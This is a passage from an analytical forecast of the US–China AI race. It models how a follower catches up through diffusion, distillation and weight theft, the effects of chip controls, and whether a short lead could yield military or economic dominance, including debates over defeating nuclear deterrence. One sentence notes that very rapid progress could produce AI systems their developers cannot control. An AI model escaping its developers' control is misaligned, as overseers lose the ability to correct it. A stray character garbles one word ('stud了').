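| Falls steadily from 2 to 1 | 1.5 |
| Stays at 2 | 2 |
| Climbs steadily from 2 to 4 | 3 |
| Stays at 2 until July, then climbs steadily to 10 | 4 |
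| Climbs steadily from 2 to 10 | 6 |

In a year, the leader seems most likely to make as much progress as would have taken two to four years at the old pace. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next twelve months, although it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Agents' success on research tasks is still rising, and the laboratories' newest internal models are better than those the public can test. These are reasons to expect the pace to hold or increase.

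Making six years of progress at the old pace would require much more. The overall pace would have to reach six times the old one by July. If compute still supplies half of the old pace, algorithms would have to improve 11 times as fast as before. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, that would take the equivalent of about 170 times as much top-level research talent. Agents that recently achieved 15 percent or less of the gain from a human training method would have to become excellent researchers within months. The pace of progress in 2026 makes this possible but not likely.

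A technical obstacle or a political decision could lead to the low end. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the leading laboratories to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. If the laboratories agree on limits and keep to them, the leader could advance by less than two years of progress at the old pace, however capable its automated researchers are.

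A faster starting pace also makes the present gap bigger in old-pace years. If the leader has been advancing at 1.9 times the old rate, a seven-month lag equals about 1.1 old-pace years, almost twice the 0.58 in the worked example.

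## Projecting how fast the rival could catch up

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. To project its progress, the forecaster estimates how much each contributes and how each will change in the coming year. The available estimates suggest that China's lag would roughly double, to a little over a year, if its laboratories could learn nothing from American ones. Nobody has measured diffusion directly, so these estimates rely on rough judgments and on the size of the American advantage in compute.

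### A model of the follower

In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower gains an amount *a* each month from its own research. Diffusion adds a fraction *d* of the gap *G*, so the follower's total speed is *a* + *dG*. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed, which falls as there is less left to learn. Solving the equation gives:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d*, where *u* = *dG* ÷ *a*

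Here *G* is the gap at the moment the leader halts, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at that moment.

If the follower had been keeping pace, the leader was also moving at *a* + *dG*, so the calendar lag was *G* ÷ (*a* + *dG*). Catching up would take that long if the follower could hold its present speed. Because it slows down, the catch-up time equals the lag multiplied by (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*. This factor is one without diffusion and rises as the follower depends more on the leader.

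Suppose the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve. The factor is then two, which requires *u* to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80 percent, of the follower's progress. If one unit is a month of the leader's progress before it halts, the gap starts at six units and falls to 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest.

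A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it. In the example, the threshold is a fifth of the leader's old pace. At half its old pace, the leader would stay ahead indefinitely, but the lag would shrink towards four and a half months and the catch-up time towards seven months.

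The same equation limits the lag when the leader speeds up. If the leader moves at a steady pace *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*) ÷ *d*. Dividing by *v* gives the lag, which is always less than 1 ÷ *d*. In the example, the lag stays below 7.5 months even if the leader becomes a hundred times faster, because a wider gap gives the follower more to learn.

The most doubtful part of the model is its assumption that a follower ten times as far behind would learn ten times as much each month. The follower would need enough researchers and chips to use all of it, and the leader would have to stay as open as before. If greater secrecy halved *d*, the ceiling would double to 15 months.

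### Where the inputs come from

Gan took the six and twelve months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, and describes them as judgments. The project put the American lead at about four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasoned that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan's 80 percent is a numerical version of this belief, so it is not independent evidence for the belief.

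The result is also sensitive to the lag. In the table, the catch-up time stays at twelve months while the lag varies across the project's range. Gan calculated the diffusion shares, and the last two columns follow from the same formulas.

| Lag | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 24% | 67 months |
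| 6 months | 80% | 13% | 30 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 7% | 19 months |

In Gan's full model, the follower's research speeds up as its compute and AI systems improve. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, and the follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. China's real share is larger, at about 6 percent of the American amount, based on a December 2026 estimate by 80,000 Hours that the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China.

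Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a sixteenth of the compute would give China a quarter of the American speed at the same level of ability, rather than the 13 percent in Gan's main case. Gan finds that a follower at 27 percent of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months. An estimate of twelve months may therefore be too long, unless China spreads its chips across so many companies that none of them can use its share as effectively.

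### An estimate based on compute

ChinaTalk reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, that estimates the lead from compute rather than from a guess about catch-up time. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI ability has grown with compute in the past, IFP expects this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation recovers about half of that, leaving a lag of about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lag.

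The conversion from compute to months is uncertain. By IFP's figures, each doubling of the American compute advantage is worth a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would make a sixteenfold advantage worth 14 to 29 months. Diffusion would then have to erase 8 to 22 months of that lead to explain a lag of about six and a half months.

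IFP and Gan also differ on what would happen if diffusion stopped. On IFP's reasoning, Chinese laboratories would fall to about 13 months behind and then stay there, provided their compute grew as fast as America's. In Gan's simple model, they would advance a fifth as fast as American laboratories, so a six-month lag would grow to nearly 16 months after a year and keep growing. The two estimates are close after one year but far apart after three.

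*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes that Chinese progress depends on American models. It accepts that distilled data gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. This is easier to reconcile with IFP's estimate than with Gan's, because a laboratory could lose six months once and still make most of its progress on its own.

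### Papers, products and people

A publication can help a follower even if it omits the method, as with OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it from limited public information within seven months of its release.

Copying still takes time and compute. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need to train a model with it, which might take three months, half of a six-month lag. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing research. American laboratories also read Chinese papers, so open publication narrows the gap only if the follower learns more from it than the leader does.

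Products reveal more than papers because anyone can use them and see what they do well. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories also use American models as tools in their own research. ChinaTalk explains that leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later, at much lower prices. A follower can therefore save money by buying later, without copying anyone's model.

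Companies learn from the researchers they recruit from competitors, but this helps China less than one might expect because American companies can usually pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn the equivalent of $100,000 to $200,000.

The larger change is that fewer researchers are going to the United States at all. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in 2025 alone. This strengthens China's own research, but over time fewer people will return to China with experience of American laboratories.

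### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The think tank CNAS (2026) uses the term *adversarial distillation* for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its control. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks.

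Distillation lets the follower skip some of the most compute-intensive training. American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5 percent in early 2024. Most of a model's attempts in this training fail, but a follower can train directly on the successful answers. In one study, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's best model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

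How much compute distillation saves depends on the range of abilities the follower wants. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. For a broad range of tasks, Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a developer manage with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. IFP similarly estimates that distillation could recover half the delay, in months, caused by a sixteenfold compute disadvantage, which is equivalent to a fourfold saving. Both estimates draw on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

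ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers a rough test of how a company fares without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, he reasoned that distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to overtake the leader. Zhang had little reason to invent a disadvantage for his own products, though one company's experience cannot show how much forgoing distillation slows progress.

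The American laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and improving their detection of suspicious use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The measures may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

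Even a 90 percent reduction could leave a lot of data. At the rate Anthropic reported in September, the five firms were collecting about 36 million messages a month. A tenth of that is 3.6 million, more than four times the number of examples in the DeepSeek study, although a frontier model needs far more data than a small one. ChinaTalk adds that hiding a model's reasoning protects coding ability less well, because customers still need to see the code and the model's actions. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

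### Theft of model weights

In Gan's equation, diffusion closes the gap gradually, but stealing a model would close much of it at once. Suppose the leader is at 354 points and gaining 20 a month, while the follower is at 214. If the follower steals a model that the leader finished three months ago, it jumps to 294 points. The gap falls from 140 points to 60, and the lag from seven months to three.

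A rival that stole the leader's model would not necessarily stay close behind. It would need chips to run the model, and more chips to do research with it. In AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, China steals both algorithmic secrets and trained model weights but never fully closes the gap.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. In August 2026, AI Futures Project judged that American companies were still far from secure enough to stop such a theft. It argued that racing to superhuman AI could therefore give China the same AI soon afterwards, and that a slower pace with better security might produce a larger lead.

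A forecaster has to treat theft as a separate possibility with its own probability. Averaging it into *d* would hide that the lag would hardly change in most years and would collapse in one.

### Building the next model with the leader's last one

Parker Whitfill, who studied compute bottlenecks with Wu, has questioned whether automated research would preserve a lead. A laboratory might use its sixth model to build its seventh, and its seventh to build its eighth. If it then releases the eighth, a rival can use that model to build a ninth. The rival may even finish the ninth before the laboratory does, having spent nothing on developing the seventh or eighth.

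The leader might not release the eighth model. It could keep its best system for its own research and sell a weaker or more specialised one, or it could limit how much outsiders can use the best one. Contracts that forbid customers from building competing models are harder to enforce. Keeping models internal is expensive, though, because the leader needs revenue to pay for compute and its domestic competitors may release something similar. Developers currently release models usually weeks or months after they start using them internally, and a delay that short slows a fast follower but does not stop it.

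Gan's calibration suggests that access to the leader's model becomes more valuable as automation advances. At the start, a follower six months behind could do research only about 14 percent faster with the leader's model than with its own. Near the end, a follower just three months behind could do research about three times as fast with the leader's model, because those last three months bring half of all the progress in Gan's scenario. The leader therefore has the most reason to keep its models internal near the end.

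Daniel Kokotajlo has claimed that automated laboratories will leak less. This seems plausible, since copies of an AI system don't change employers or discuss their work with friends, and a laboratory that relies on them can let fewer people see its methods. But automation also puts more of the laboratory's expertise into a single set of weights, so leaks might be much more damaging even if they become rarer. A spy who copied the weights would obtain the equivalent of the laboratory's research staff.

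A follower would also need the equipment to use what it obtained. Researchers at Chinese laboratories suggest, according to Hindustan Times, that AI systems able to build their own successors may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have. Whitfill's argument is therefore strong only while the leader sells its best models and most of the work is thinking and coding rather than running large experiments.

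### The follower's own compute

In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, which would have given the United States a fivefold advantage over China. The estimates from late 2026 are around sixteenfold. Some of the difference may be because IFP compares leading laboratories, while the older estimate counts chips by country.

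Spending also suggests a large gap. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would struggle to match American spending even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

A follower can partly compensate for having fewer chips by concentrating them in one project. In the AI 2027 scenario, China puts two-thirds of its compute into a single national project, giving it 10 percent of the world's total, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The Chinese project would then have at least half as much compute as its strongest competitor.

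With a sixteenfold gap between the countries, the same policy would achieve much less. If the leading American company still had between a fifth and a quarter of American compute, it would have about five to six times as much as a Chinese project with two-thirds of China's. China's government may not want such a project. In April 2026, Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry, health care and public services rather than to achieve artificial general intelligence.

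Talent could also make up for some of the compute shortage. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work outside China. The AI Futures Project's estimate of returns to talent implies that four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast. If a sixteenth of the compute gives a quarter of the speed, a fourfold advantage in talent would raise that to a little under half.

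Even this may be optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. A shortage of compute can encourage bold experiments in efficiency, and DeepSeek has run important ones. But Epoch AI notes that the transformer (the design behind modern language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

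The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese companies have kept buying and renting them in other ways. Anthropic cites federal charges accusing a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. Export law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

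In autumn 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on data centres that rent capacity to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has spare capacity and a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of advanced chips. The spare capacity is good evidence that the rules have had an effect, since data-centre owners would prefer to rent it out. The reported delays suggest that Chinese companies have not yet found enough replacements.

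Losing these chips would slow China's research less than proportionally. If speed rises with the square root of compute, a follower that lost 44 percent of its research compute would work 25 percent more slowly. In Gan's full model, a 25 percent cut in the follower's own speed lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. By IFP's conversion, halving China's compute would eventually add a little over three months to the lag, before counting distillation. The effect would appear gradually, as Chinese companies trained new models with fewer chips.

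China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, whose Ascend chips DeepSeek is adopting. According to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Huawei could still be expanding quickly, because the percentage would halve if Huawei doubled its output while Nvidia quadrupled its own. Chinese manufacturers lack the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips and cannot yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. DeepSeek also has to rewrite software it built for Nvidia's chips.

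Electricity supply is not limiting China's progress. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to SAN, while the United States added 54. Cheap and plentiful power makes it easier to run less efficient chips. This advantage will matter more if China becomes able to mass-produce AI chips, or if American data centres have to wait for power.

### Whether chip controls widen the lead

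Anthropic's case for export controls rests on its view that more compute leads to better algorithms, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. It expects this benefit to grow as AI systems take over research. The company has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition, but Chinese executives have said similar things about the chip shortage. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with America may be widening.

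RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains why China can produce strong models despite effective controls. A company can often gather enough chips for one good training run. Supplying a whole industry is much harder, because many companies need chips at once, both to run experiments and to serve customers. A single impressive Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

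The opposing argument is that controls speed up substitution. If Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money, experience and software written for its products. A similar argument applies to distillation, since a laboratory that cannot copy rivals' models this way has to learn to do the work itself. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may regret shutting their rivals out, because China could be harder to contain if it reaches the frontier on its own than if it follows.

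Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls began, and that its chips show little sign of challenging American ones. The controls may still have affected Chinese investment, because nobody knows how much China would have spent without them.

The two arguments mostly concern different periods. In the next year or two, Huawei is limited by production rather than demand, so extra demand from companies that have lost access to Nvidia does little to increase output until manufacturers have built new factories and obtained better machines. Over ten years, sales to those companies could pay for both. Even the AI Futures Project, which strongly favours controls, estimated in 2025 that China might make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, and by the late 2030s if it became strict. For a forecast of 2027, it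 is therefore reasonable to assume that controls slow the follower down.

### The follower's progress in 2027

The simple version of Gan's model shows what the changes of late 2026 could do over a year. In the table, the follower starts six months behind with a twelve-month catch-up time, and the leader keeps its present pace.

| What happens to the follower | Lag after a year | Catch-up time after a year |
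|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 6 months | 12 months |
| Its own research slows by half | 6.6 months | 17 months |
| Diffusion falls by half | 9.3 months | 21 months |
| Both fall by half | 10.1 months | 31 months |
| Diffusion stops completely | 15.6 months | 77 months |

Chip controls could thus have a large effect that hardly shows in the lag. While the leader keeps advancing, a follower with fewer chips can stay close by learning from it. The follower's weaker research would become obvious only if the leader stopped advancing or stopped leaking information. An analyst who looks only at the lag may conclude that chip controls are useless, even though they have added five months to the catch-up time.

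Doubling the leader's speed for the whole year would change each lag by at most about a month, although it would lengthen the catch-up times. The lag depends much more on whether the follower can keep learning than on how quickly the leader advances.

Diffusion is very unlikely to stop completely in 2027, because papers, products and conversations will continue to spread ideas and distillers will look for ways around the new defences. A fall in diffusion of about a quarter to a half seems plausible if those defences hold and leading laboratories keep more of their best models internal. The lag would then grow by one to four months over the year, depending also on how many chips Chinese companies lose. It could instead shrink if a theft succeeds or American laboratories release their best models sooner.

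## Turning a lead in AI into military or economic power

A lead in AI gives a bloc military or economic power only once it has turned better models into weapons, factories and products. This usually takes several years, while the lead could plausibly reach about a year by the end of 2027. Hacking is the main exception, because a developer can use a new model to attack computers as soon as it is trained. Some analysts expect AI to speed up the other uses so much that a lead of months would let a bloc dominate the world. Others reply that nuclear weapons, slow manufacturing and hostile rivals would prevent this.

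### From a better model to a fielded weapon

Suppose in January 2027 the leader has a model that can design a much better military drone, and the follower gets an equally good model a year later. The leader's engineers still have to complete the design, test prototypes, build production lines and mass-produce the drones. The armed forces then have to connect the drones to their existing radios and command systems, and train people to use them. The table gives three illustrative schedules.

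| Stage | Usual pace | AI speeds up design only | AI and robots speed up every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Testing | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Manufacture | 18 months | 18 months | 4 months |
| Deployment | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Training of forces | 12 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Total | 60 months | 49 months | 11 months |

At the usual pace, the leader finishes the design just as its lead in models ends, and it fields the drone four years later. Making design twelve times as fast saves less than a fifth of the total time. The last schedule is the only one on which the leader fields the drone before the follower has a model that could design it. That schedule would require AI systems to replace most flight tests with reliable simulations, robots to convert existing factories within weeks, and drones that need hardly any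 human operators.

After the follower catches up in models, it still has to go through the same development stages. The leader's head start in the field therefore equals its lead in models plus the follower's development time minus the leader's. If the leader is one year ahead in models and both sides take five years to develop a drone, the leader fields its drone a year earlier. If the follower takes four years, they field their drones at the same time, and if it takes less than four, the follower fields its drone first. The longer the leader's development takes, the more time the follower has to steal the design or prepare a defence.

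Hacking avoids most of these stages because it needs no factory. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, but repairs are often slow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that power grids and water systems can run software with known flaws for years or even decades, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's developer has gone out of business. A bloc with a lead of a few months in hacking could therefore do real damage, even if the same lead in drone design would not affect a war fought that year.

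### How long armed forces take

The five-year total in the example is the US Department of Defense's target for its faster route for buying weapons. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports that the average time major programmes take to deliver even an initial capability has risen to more than 12 years. At that pace, a follower whose programmes took 10 percent less time would save more than 14 months, enough to cancel a one-year lead in models.

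The faster route often falls short too. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 relied on immature technologies. These are the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, including submarines and missiles, so the averages are a poor guide to cheap drones or software. But a weapon that an AI system had just invented would be immature technology of the kind that causes delays.

The US Army's augmented-reality headset shows how hard it can be to adopt even a product that already exists. In November 2018 the Army hired Microsoft to adapt the HoloLens, a headset it already sold, to show soldiers maps and targets during close combat. More than seven years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) listed the programme among those that had yet to deliver.

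*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) concludes that making a technology work for a military is often harder than inventing it. Armed forces have to fit it into old systems, reform how they buy equipment and sometimes reorganise their units. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and something commanders trust enough to rely on. Many models also run only in distant data centres, and an enemy would try to cut the connection to them.

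Armed forces can move much faster in an emergency. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb within about three years of its start in 1942, at a cost that Hendrycks and his co-authors put at 0.4 percent of American output. Ukraine has adapted its drones continually while fighting. The Pentagon's peacetime averages are therefore a poor guide to what a government would do if it believed its survival was at stake.

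Slow adoption doesn't necessarily help the follower. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) stud了 how electricity changed warfare between the late nineteenth and the mid-twentieth century. It found that the effects were broad but delayed, and depended on how closely a military was linked to a strong civilian electrical industry. A leading military with such links could extend its advantage. If AI follows this pattern, the bloc with the stronger industry will benefit most, whichever bloc has the best model in a given year.

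### The argument that a short lead could be decisive

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main comparison is the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, even though Iraq had had time to dig in. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

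The coalition, however, was ahead in equipment that its factories had already built and its soldiers had trained with. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to speed up manufacturing and training as well as research. Aschenbrenner expects this. He thinks AI systems will solve robotics, and that robot factories will then multiply and produce billions of drones.

He thinks that if AI improved very quickly, a leader only months ahead could shut down its rival's forces by hacking and threaten the rival's leaders with small drone swarms before rebuilding its own forces.

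Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with *subnuclear dominance* could subdue its opponents in most conflicts but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure might be enough for this level. A state with a *strategic monopoly* could also prevent nuclear retaliation, for example by finding every submarine or shooting down every missile. They believe that even a tenfold speed-up of AI research might let a state pull far enough ahead to dominate.

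Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense of complete world domination. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner such an advantage over other states only if it both increased military capability too quickly for rivals to keep up and undermined nuclear deterrence.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that such a leap is likely. They argue that even if very advanced AI could easily defeat today's AI, it might not defeat AI that is only slightly worse. If so, dominance would depend on how much better the leader's systems are, and being first to a particular level would not be enough. They add that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

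The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. It had only about nine bombs at the end of 1946, and it did not carry out the preventive nuclear attacks that Bertrand Russell suggested. Superintelligence could give a wider advantage than one type of bomb, but a leader would still need enough weapons to win and the will to use them.

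### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

*Situational Awareness* describes several ways to remove a rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors could locate quiet submarines and mobile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could slip in and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that an attacker would need thousands of steps to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse, and could not confidently estimate its chance of success.

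Destroying a country's entire nuclear arsenal is difficult even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate hiding places, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13 percent. If missile defences then stop 90 percent of any surviving weapons that the country launches, the probability that nothing gets through rises to 82 percent, which still leaves the attacker with an 18 percent chance of losing at least one city.

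The chances may not be independent, however. If one intrusion into the command network could disable every weapon, the attacker would not need to find each one. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these networks from outside systems more thoroughly and use paper code tables. He also thinks cyberattacks would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them physically or overthrow the government.

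A country that feared better missile defences could deliver its weapons in other ways. It could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Submarines could also move to large lakes, out of reach of an enemy navy.

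The main weakness in Fearon's argument is that these countermeasures also take time. If the leader could field a new weapon within a few months of inventing it, its rival might not be able to build new submarines or move its warheads fast enough. But some responses, such as keeping bombers in the air or adding decoys, take much less time than building a system that can find and destroy every warhead. A state that already has a large, well-hidden arsenal would therefore probably keep some ability to retaliate throughout a rival's one-year lead.

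Subnuclear dominance is easier to imagine. Fearon accepts that better targeting or hacking could help a state seize territory that its nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital, and gives a Chinese attack on American forces near Taiwan as an example. He guesses that AI will favour defenders in land wars, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. Subnuclear dominance could decide a regional war without letting the winner dictate terms to the United States or China.

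### Theft, sabotage and attack

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival need not wait for the leader to turn its lead into weapons. The rival could steal the model, sabotage the project or fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors also expect sabotage, and believe that the threat of it already restrains any state that might seek a strategic monopoly. Large data centres are easy to see from space and hard to protect.

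Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence also gives a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let one state defeat all the others, a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack before the leader finished building it. The leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves.

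The last of these conditions may hold at present. A bloc six months behind can still hope to catch up, and an attack on the leader could start a nuclear war. The rival would be more tempted to attack if the lag grew, especially if it expected the leader to cut off its remaining access to models and chips. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States did not attack. That restraint is only weak evidence about a future AI race, because the United States was far stronger than China and could tolerate a small Chinese arsenal.

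Sabotage might not work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that destroying data centres does not erase better algorithms, and that AI could help developers defend their networks. If hacking then stopped working, the only way to halt the leader would be a military strike, which would carry a higher risk of escalation.

The leader would also lose its advantage if it lost control of the AI. Both papers point out that the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead is also the most likely to produce systems that their developers cannot control.

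Each position depends on a premise that the others reject or doubt.

| Position | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| A short lead is decisive (*Situational Awareness*) | AI speeds up production as well as research, or hacking alone is enough, and the leader can prevent nuclear retaliation |
| The threat of sabotage prevents a monopoly (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Rivals notice the project in time and can stop it without starting a larger war |
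| Nuclear deterrence survives (Fearon) | Hiding and replacing weapons stays easier than finding them all |
| The lead is unlikely to become large enough (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | AI improves gradually, or rivals can keep stealing, copying or interfering |
| Racing provokes war (Katzke and Futerman) | Governments believe superintelligence would be decisive and act rationally to survive |

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

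A bloc could also gain power without threatening anyone, by growing so much faster than other economies that it dwarfed them. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025).

Normal economic growth is roughly exponential. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all cognitive and physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and build still more workers, so the growth rate itself would rise. He notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

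Davidson illustrates the idea with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two isolated economies start with outputs of 60 and 40 and *k* is 0.0005 a year, the larger initially grows at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent.

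| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Larger economy's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% | 4% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

The larger economy's share barely changes for the first decade and then rises very quickly. In the formula, its output becomes infinite after 33 years and four months, when the smaller economy has only tripled. A physical limit would slow real growth before then, so the argument works only if that limit is high enough for the leader to pull far ahead first. Davidson thinks an economy with the best possible technology could plausibly double in weeks.

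The timing depends on the initial growth rate. If the larger economy started out growing fast enough to double its output in the first year, the changes in the table would take about two years instead of 33.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson argues that because countries trade with one another, the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of a country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely among themselves and had the same technology, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

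The United States and its allies together already produce at least half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could also pass half on its own by leading in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that an equivalent rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is already a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 percent.

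No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. In that case, the leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others. It could also separate from them gradually, or threaten to separate to get a favourable trade deal.

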